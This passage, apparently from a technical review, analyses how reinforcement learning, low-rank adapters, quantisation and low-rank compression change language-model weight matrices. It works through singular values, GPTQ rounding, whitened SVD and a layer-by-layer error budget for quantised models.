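Small changes in the singular values could still be essential to what the model learned. *ISO* tests this by combining the singular vectors of the model after reinforcement learning with the singular values of its base. This hybrid kept most of the improvement in performance. A hybrid with the base model's vectors and the trained model's values did not show comparable gains.

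However, restoring the old singular values is a very small edit. Over all the matrices together, ρ was 3%, so the edit changes only 0.09% of the update's squared Frobenius norm. Altaf's test of Timber changed a larger share of the update, also without a measurable effect.

Training with the singular values fixed from the start is a more demanding test. The *ISO* optimiser does this by updating only the left and right singular vectors and making them perpendicular again after each step. On Qwen3-4B-Base, it averaged 47.0% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.8% for the best AdamW run. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, also letting the singular values change made almost no difference (29.6% instead of 29.4%), while training the singular values alone gave only a limited improvement.

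These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. The earlier experiments accidentally gave the new optimiser a learning-rate adjustment that AdamW lacked. The corrected figures still show that a model can learn through reinforcement learning without changing the singular values of its weight matrices. This is possible because layers with the same singular values can compute very different outputs.

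### Which weights change

Zhu and colleagues also looked at individual weights, defining the principal weights as the positions with the largest entries after truncating the SVD of W to its top k terms. Compared with chance, reinforcement learning changed fewer of these weights and more of the weights that were small to begin with.

Rounding can produce part of this pattern. A change of 0.0001 alters the stored value of a weight of 0.02, but the same change to a weight of 0.2 is lost to rounding. An update that moved every weight equally would therefore appear to leave the large ones unchanged, and these are often principal weights too.

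Rounding may also help explain why separate runs change many of the same weights. In one block of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, five reinforcement learning runs used different data. For a typical pair of runs, the positions changed in both made up 55% to 60% of those changed in either, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. All five runs started from the same weights, so rounding would hide small changes to the same large weights in each run.

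Freezing some of the weights is a more direct test. After 320 steps, average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 53.8% when only the principal half of the weights was trained, 55.4% when only the other half was trained, and 57.4% when all of them were. After 500 steps, the accuracies from training each half still differed by 1.5 percentage points. This supports the claim that the principal weights are less useful in reinforcement learning, but the gap is modest and the paper reports no repeated runs.

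Zhu and colleagues regard another experiment as causal evidence that the structure of the pre-trained weights steers the updates. In two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base, they rotated the outputs of the value matrix with an orthogonal matrix and reversed the rotation in the output matrix. They also reordered the attention heads in one of these layers. The network still computed the same function. After reinforcement learning, the positions of the updated weights in these two layers matched those from an ordinary run no better than chance, while the match remained high in the other layers.

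The rotation changes the coordinates of the weights but not their singular values, so the experiment cannot show that the singular values influence the updates. Under plain gradient descent, replacing W with RW, where R is orthogonal, turns the gradient G into RG and the update E into RE. The large entries of RE are in different positions from those of E, so the overlap could fall even if both networks learned the same thing.

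Rotating the final update back before comparing it with the ordinary update would separate a change of coordinates from a change in what the model learned. The two updates could differ even after this rotation because Adam scales each entry separately, so rotating the weights does not simply rotate its steps.

### Adapters that start in the main directions

If reinforcement learning works best away from the main directions of W, an adapter that starts in those directions should be a poor choice. PiSSA is such an adapter. It sets

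B = UᵣΣᵣ^½ and A = Σᵣ^½Vᵣᵀ

where Uᵣ, Σᵣ and Vᵣ hold the top r singular vectors and values of W. It subtracts the initial BA from the frozen weights, so the model's outputs are the same as before at the start of training.

PiSSA can outperform standard LoRA in supervised fine-tuning, but Zhu and colleagues found no clear gain in reinforcement learning. They compared the two methods on the 1.5-billion-parameter model at three ranks and three learning rates, and on Llama-3.2-3B at one rank. At higher learning rates, PiSSA often collapsed earlier than LoRA. They attribute these results to PiSSA's use of the main directions.

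Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR*, found that this can't be the whole explanation, because MiLoRA, an adapter that starts in the directions with the smallest singular values, collapsed too. Both methods produced larger gradients and a larger KL divergence than standard LoRA.

They point to the size of the initial A and B as well as their directions. If G is the gradient with respect to W, a small step of plain gradient descent on both matrices changes their product by approximately

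−η(GAᵀA + BBᵀG)

In PiSSA, AᵀA = VᵣΣᵣVᵣᵀ, so the first term multiplies the gradient along each vᵢ by σᵢ. A direction with a singular value of 50 gets a step 50 times as large as it would if A had perpendicular rows of length 1. The second term does the same for the left singular vectors.

Removing this scaling gives an adapter called LoRA-RLPO, which starts with A = Vᵣᵀ and B = 0. It uses the same main input directions as PiSSA, yet Zhang and colleagues report that it trained stably and outperformed standard LoRA on mathematics benchmarks. A second unscaled version, which starts from the weakest input directions, also outperformed LoRA.

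Starting in the main directions is therefore not harmful in itself. The formula explains MiLoRA less well, because multiplying by very small singular values should make its first steps smaller under plain gradient descent. Zhang and colleagues attribute both failures to scaling combined with the choice of subspace.

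## Budgeting the error of quantisation and compression

Quantisation and compression add an update E to each weight matrix of a finished model to save memory, while aiming to change the outputs as little as possible. An error budget lists how much error each layer adds, how much the later layers amplify it, and how large the total error should be at the output.

### Rounding as an update

Rounding to the nearest multiple of a fixed step moves each weight by at most half a step. If the step is small compared with the spread of the weights, the errors are close to uniform within that range, and their standard deviation is the step divided by √12.

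A common 4-bit scheme gives each row of W its own step, equal to the row's largest absolute weight divided by 7. If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 Gaussian matrix with standard deviation 0.02, the largest absolute weight in a row is typically about 0.077, so the step is about 0.011 and the errors have standard deviation 0.0032. The formula for random matrices gives the error E a spectral norm of 128 × 0.0032 ≈ 0.41, compared with 2.56 for W, so the relative update size is 16%. The ratio of the Frobenius norms is also 16%, and so is the typical relative output shift for inputs unrelated to W and E.

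| Bits | Allowed multiples of the step | Step | Relative update size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −127 to 127 | 0.0006 | 0.9% |
| 4 | −7 to 7 | 0.011 | 16% |
| 3 | −3 to 3 | 0.026 | 37% |
| 2 | −1 to 1 | 0.077 | 92% |

The uniform model fails at 2 bits, where it would give an error of 111%. About 95% of the weights round to zero at that precision, so most of the error is the negative of W.

### Outliers and correlated errors

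A single outlier can increase the rounding error across its whole row. Suppose one weight in the example is 0.77, ten times the usual maximum. The step for its row rises to 0.11, and more than 99% of the other weights in the row round to zero. The error in that row has length about 1.3. The spectral norm of a matrix is at least the length of any of its rows, so this one weight out of 16.8 million triples ‖E‖₂.

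Giving each small group of weights its own step limits the outlier's effect to its own group. Another remedy is to rotate the weights before rounding. For any orthogonal matrix Q, Wx = (WQᵀ)(Qx), so an engineer can round WQᵀ instead of W and apply Q to the inputs. A randomised Hadamard transform is a rotation whose entries here are all 1/64 or −1/64. It spreads the outlier over the whole row in pieces of size 0.012, and the step grows by only about 11%.

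Rotation does not always help. In *Revisiting Error Feedback for Model Quantization*, with eight levels per weight, it lowered the perplexity of Llama-2-7B from 11.3 to 9.1. In small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, it increased the output error at every precision tested.

Real rounding errors can also violate the random-matrix formula's assumptions. For instance, when the grid is too narrow, every clipped weight moves towards zero. Many quantisation methods are also designed to produce correlated errors that cancel on real inputs.

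### Minimising the error on calibration inputs

Let the columns of X be N calibration inputs. Then ‖EX‖_F² = N·tr(ECEᵀ), where C is the second-moment matrix of those inputs, so minimising ‖EX‖_F minimises the rms output shift on them. On a fixed grid, rounding each weight to the nearest value minimises ‖E‖_F, so any method that reduces the output shift further must do so with a larger weight error.

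GPTQ, a widely used method, rounds the weights in a row one at a time and adjusts those it has not yet rounded. If rounding moves weight i by p, the change to the row that disturbs the outputs least is

p · C⁻¹eᵢ/(C⁻¹)ᵢᵢ

where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere.

For example, suppose GPTQ quantises the row (0.4, 0.3) with a step of 1. Both inputs have mean square 1 and their product averages 0.9, so they usually have the same sign. GPTQ rounds 0.4 down to 0, then adds 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 to the second weight, which becomes 0.66 and rounds up to 1.

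| Method | Rounded row | Length of weight error | Rms output shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest value | (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| GPTQ | (0, 1) | 0.81 | 0.38 |

The weight error is 61% longer, but the output shift is 44% smaller because the two errors have opposite signs and mostly cancel.

If the rounding errors were independent with the same variance, the expected squared shift would be that variance times a number that depends only on C and the method. In the example, this number is 2 for nearest rounding and 1.19 for GPTQ. *Revisiting Error Feedback for Model Quantization* proves that no combination of rotation and compensation can lower it below n·det(C)^(1/n), where n is the number of weights in the row. Here the minimum is 0.87.

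On the MNIST networks, the theoretically best combination halved the predicted error compared with compensation alone, but the measured output error rose at every precision, and more than fivefold with two levels per weight. The theory assumes a fixed quantisation step, but rotation can widen the range of the weights and so enlarge the step. Compensation can also push weights outside the grid's range.

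### The best low-rank replacement

Low-rank compression replaces W with a matrix B of rank k, stored as two thin factors. Plain SVD truncation minimises ‖W − B‖_F. To minimise the mean squared output shift instead, write it as

mean of ‖(W − B)x‖² = ‖WC^½ − BC^½‖_F²

The best B follows in three steps.

1. If C is invertible, multiplying by C^½ does not change the rank, so BC^½ can be any matrix of rank at most k.
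2. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the best choice for BC^½ is the SVD of WC^½ truncated to k terms, written (WC^½)ₖ.
3. Multiplying by C^(−½) gives B = (WC^½)ₖC^(−½).

The remaining rms shift is the root-sum-square of the discarded singular values of WC^½. This method is called whitening because the transformed inputs C^(−½)x have equal mean square in every direction.

The formula simplifies to B = UₖUₖᵀW, where Uₖ holds the top k left singular vectors of WC^½. These vectors are also the top k eigenvectors of WCWᵀ, the second-moment matrix of the layer's outputs. The best replacement therefore keeps the k output directions with the largest mean square, and computing it doesn't require inverting C.

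Suppose W = diag(10, 1), and the inputs have rms size 0.01 along the first axis and 1 along the second. Then WC^½ = diag(0.1, 1), so the two methods keep different directions at rank one.

| Method | Axis kept | Rms output shift | Largest shift for a unit input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SVD | first | 1 | 1 |
| Whitened SVD | second | 0.1 | 10 |

The original outputs have an rms length of about 1, so plain truncation loses almost all of the layer's output on these inputs, while truncation with whitening loses 10%. Plain truncation has the smaller error in the worst case, however. If the calibration sample misses a kind of input that lies along the first axis, the whitened layer will fail on such inputs.

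Low-rank factorisation alone saves little memory. Two rank-k factors of an m × n matrix store k(m + n) numbers, so a 4,096 × 4,096 layer needs a rank below 2,048 to save anything. Saving 20% means keeping 1,638 of the 4,096 singular directions and discarding the other 60%. For a Gaussian W and evenly spread inputs, that shifts the output by about 43% of its rms length. Rounding the same layer from 16 bits to 4 saves almost 75% of the memory and shifts the output by 16%. Truncation can compete with rounding only if the singular values of WC^½ fall much faster than those of a Gaussian matrix.

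When an engineer combines quantisation with low-rank compression, it makes sense to choose the rank from the original weights, because rounding noise hides how quickly their spectrum falls. Huang and colleagues prove that uniform quantisation similarly raises the stable rank of embeddings and gradients with power-law spectra.

### Low-rank error correction

A low-rank matrix can also reduce the error of a rounded layer. The layer keeps its low-precision weights W + E and adds a rank-r correction in higher precision. The same derivation, with E in place of W, gives the best correction, −UᵣUᵣᵀE, where Uᵣ now holds the top r left singular vectors of EC^½. *QERA* derives an equivalent closed form.

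For the Gaussian layer with evenly spread inputs, a low-rank correction is a poor use of memory. The largest singular values of the noise are nearly equal, so a rank-64 correction removes at most about 6% of the mean squared shift. Storing it with 16-bit entries adds half a bit per weight. Rounding with a step √2 times smaller would use about the same extra memory and halve the mean squared shift.

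The comparison reverses when the inputs are concentrated. If 90% of their mean squared length lies along one direction, a rank-one correction removes about 90% of the mean squared shift while storing only 0.05% as many numbers as the layer. In general, a rank-one correction removes a fraction 1/r of the mean squared shift, where r is the stable rank of EC^½, so measuring r shows whether a small correction is worthwhile.

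### Equal before rounding, unequal after

The error added in each layer still doesn't determine the damage to the model. In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) trained transformers of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters with six optimisers, but used only three at the largest size. For each size, they took models with the same validation loss and rounded the weights and inputs of every linear layer to the nearest 4-bit value, with one step size per row. The table gives average accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks after rounding.

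| Optimiser | 125M | 350M | 760M | 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shampoo | 45.7% | 53.9% | 59.3% | 63.9% |
| AdamW | 45.2% | 49.2% | 59.2% | 62.5% |
| Scion | 46.0% | 49.8% | 53.7% | – |
| PSGD | 47.4% | 50.1% | 52.1% | – |
| Muon | 45.2% | 47.4% | 50.0% | 47.8% |
| SOAP | 46.4% | 49.1% | 46.2% | – |

The models performed similarly before rounding, so rounding caused almost all of the differences afterwards. Muon produced the most accurate unrounded models at most sizes, but its 1.5-billion-parameter model lost far more from rounding than the other two. Shampoo, which rescales gradients using estimates of curvature, did best after rounding from 350 million parameters upwards. Its lead over AdamW was sometimes tiny, and at 500 million parameters its rounded model had the highest accuracy but also the highest test loss.

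The problem is specific to rounding after training. When Vlassis and colleagues included 4-bit rounding in training, the three optimisers finished within 0.6 percentage points of each other at 1.5 billion parameters. That method also rotates the weights and inputs before rounding, which may account for part of the improvement.

Engineers often predict rounding damage from outliers in the activations. One measure is the largest value divided by the median, and another is kurtosis, which is high when extreme values are common. Neither predicted accuracy in the 760-million-parameter models. The networks trained with Shampoo had the highest ratio of largest value to median, and those trained with Muon had the lowest.

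### Inherited error, new error and their interaction

To explain this failure, Vlassis and colleagues split the error at every layer exactly. Let x be the original input to a linear layer, δ the shift that the input has inherited from earlier layers, and ε the error from rounding activations in this layer. The output then shifts by a + b, where

a = (W + ½E)δ and b = E(x + ½δ) + ε

The vector a is the inherited error after it passes through the layer, and b is the new error. The cross term Eδ comes from both causes, so a and b each include half of it. For a nonlinear module, the same split averages each cause's contribution over the two orders of changing the input and the module.

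Dividing the squared length of the shift by the squared length of the original output y gives the relative squared error:

‖a + b‖²/‖y‖² = ‖a‖²/‖y‖² + ‖b‖²/‖y‖² + 2aᵀb/‖y‖²

The three terms are the inherited error, the new error and their interaction. The interaction is negative when the new error partly cancels the inherited one.

The gain of a layer is its inherited term divided by the relative squared error of its input. For a linear layer,

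gain = (‖(W + ½E)δ‖/‖δ‖)² ÷ (‖Wx‖/‖x‖)²

The gain is the squared ratio of how much the layer stretches the incoming error to how much it stretches the signal. Take W = diag(2, 0.5) and ignore the weight change E. The gain is 16 if the error lies along the first axis and the signal along the second, and 1/16 if they are swapped.

The gain is also the product of two ratios. The spectral ratio is (‖W + ½E‖₂/‖W‖₂)², and the alignment ratio compares how closely the error and the signal align with the direction that the matrix stretches most. In the 4-bit Gaussian example, the spectral ratio is at most 1.17 by Weyl's theorem and about 1.006 for independent noise. The measured spectral ratios were close to 1 for every optimiser, so almost all the gain came from alignment, which can't be predicted from spectral norms.

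In nearly every module of the 760-million-parameter models, inherited error made up most of the total. Outlier measures failed because they describe the new error that one layer introduces, not the amplification of inherited error. Muon's linear layers had the highest gains, while AdamW's and Shampoo's had the lowest.

The shape of the spectrum may be the reason. If a square layer's singular values are all equal, it stretches signal and error by the same factor, so the gain is 1 when E is negligible. A layer with a few large singular values can have a gain below 1 if the signal lies along their directions and the error mostly does not. Muon's equal-sized steps may produce flatter spectra, but the paper does not test this explanation.

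The relative error at the final layer correlated strongly with accuracy across the six models. Measuring it requires running the rounded model, so it is more useful for diagnosing a loss of accuracy than for predicting one.

### What makes new error large

In *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) used four methods to round only the weights of ten models from five families. They report retention, the share of above-chance accuracy that a model keeps after rounding. The table gives their results for GPTQ on Qwen3 models.

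| Bits | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 71% | 81% | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| 3 | 31% | 44% | 72% | 81% | 88% |
| 2 | 6% | 4% | 3% | 2% | 8% |

To explain the differences, they split the new error in each row of a layer into three factors. If w is a row of W and e the matching row of E, the mean squared error relative to the signal is

(‖e‖²/‖w‖²) × (eᵀCe/‖e‖²) ÷ (wᵀCw/‖w‖²)

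The first factor is the size of the weight error, the second is how strongly the inputs excite that error, and the third is the signal strength. In the two-weight example, GPTQ multiplies the first factor by 2.6 and the second by 0.12, so the product falls by 69%.

Using fewer bits mainly increased the size of the weight error, while the choice of method changed both its size and its overlap with the inputs. With the same rounded weights, GSM8K mathematics problems produced more new error than ordinary text or a commonsense test, mainly because their activations overlapped more with the weight error. Calibration on general text can therefore understate the error on mathematics.

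### Where the error grows

Zhou and colleagues also tracked the error through the Qwen3 models after 3-bit rounding. If Rₗ is the relative squared error entering block l, Gₗ the block's gain and Qₗ its new error, then

Rₗ₊₁ ≈ GₗRₗ + Qₗ

They compute the gain by passing the inherited error through the original block, without the half of E that Vlassis and colleagues include. Repeating this calculation from the first block to the last closely reproduced the measured errors, with a log-scale R² of 0.98 for the commonsense test and 0.92 for GSM8K. Because the gains came from the same rounded models, this result shows that the interaction between old and new error is usually small, but not that the gains could have been predicted in advance.

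In both studies, most of the error at a typical depth was inherited from earlier layers, but where the error grew differed. The two smallest Qwen3 models amplified errors throughout the middle layers, while the larger ones mostly passed errors on unchanged, with isolated peaks. In the 760-million-parameter models of Vlassis and colleagues, the error generally rose with depth, though unevenly. It spiked near the end of the network for AdamW and Scion, and had a flatter profile for Muon and PSGD.

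These findings can both be true, because one study rounded only weights, the other also rounded activations, and the models were trained differently. They suggest that no fixed rule, such as protecting the first or last layers, suits every model.

### Weighting errors by their effect on the final output

A method can try to avoid the errors that most affect the final output, rather than measure how errors grow. *Revisiting Error Feedback for Model Quantization*, from October 2026, estimates the shift in the network's output to first order as JEx, where J is the Jacobian of that output with respect to the layer's output. Minimising the mean of ‖JEx‖² exactly would need a matrix with one row and one column per weight. The method instead weights each calibration input in proportion to ‖J‖_F², so an input counts for more when the final output is more sensitive to the layer's output. It then mixes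 the resulting weighted second-moment matrix with C and applies the same compensation as before.

On four Llama-2 and Qwen3 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, this lowered the error in the final scores and raised next-token accuracy in all 24 matched comparisons. Perplexity fell in 21 of them. The benefit was largest at low precision. For Llama-2-7B with rotation, perplexity fell from 9.12 to 8.70 with eight levels per weight, but only from 7.45 to 7.43 with sixteen.

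In an experiment on 100 small synthetic networks, choosing the mixing strength separately for each network reduced the output error by 14% to 18%, but no single strength reduced the average error by more than about 4%. Much of the improvement may therefore come from trying nine roundings and keeping the best, which would help even without the Jacobian.

These results concern the final output, so they do not show where errors grow, but they support the conclusion that minimising layer error alone is a poor goal. In a separate test on Qwen3-8B at 2 bits, the method with the lower average layer error had a worse perplexity (2,585) than the other method (834).

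### A working budget

The recurrence gives a budget that an engineer can compute from one trial quantisation.

1. **Measure the new error.** Run each rounded block on its original calibration inputs and record Qₗ, the squared shift in its output divided by the squared length of the original output. For a single linear layer this is tr(ECEᵀ)/tr(WCWᵀ).
2. **Measure the gain.** Run each original block on its original inputs and on the inputs it receives in the rounded model. Gₗ is the relative squared error after the block divided by the relative squared error before it.
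3. **Predict the final error.** Multiply each Qₗ by the gains of all later blocks and add the results.
4. **Move the precision.** Give extra bits to the blocks with the largest products from step 3. One more bit divides Qₗ by about four. The prediction assumes that the gains stay the same, so large changes call for new measurements.

Suppose a model has 32 blocks and each adds a relative shift of 2%, so Qₗ = 0.0004. If every gain is 1, the final relative squared error is 0.0128, a shift of 11%. A worst-case bound must add the shifts themselves rather than their squares, which gives 64%. If every gain is 1.1, the shift is 28%, and it starts to matter which blocks get any extra bits.

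| Precision, with gains of 1.1 | Final relative squared error | Final relative shift |
|---|---|---|
| The same in every block | 0.080 | 28% |
| One more bit in the first 8 blocks | 0.047 | 22% |
| One more bit in the last 8 blocks | 0.077 | 28% |

The budget is an estimate rather than a guaranteed bound, because it leaves out the interaction term and covers only the measured inputs. It is safest for comparing versions of one model. When Zhou and colleagues compared models of different sizes, a single error ratio pooled over all channels and layers matched the order of retention in only 48% of pairs, no better than chance. The median channel's ratio matched it in 88% to 89% of pairs. The pooled ratio can do worse because a few very large activations can dominate it.

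The final check needs data that was not used for calibration or for choosing the precision. If the predicted error is wrong on the calibration inputs, the gains have changed or the interaction term matters. If the prediction is right on those inputs but too low on the held-out ones, the calibration sample does not represent the held-out data. The held-out set should include the tasks the model will perform, with accuracy measured separately for each, because good results on easier questions can keep the average high despite a large drop in accuracy on mathematics.
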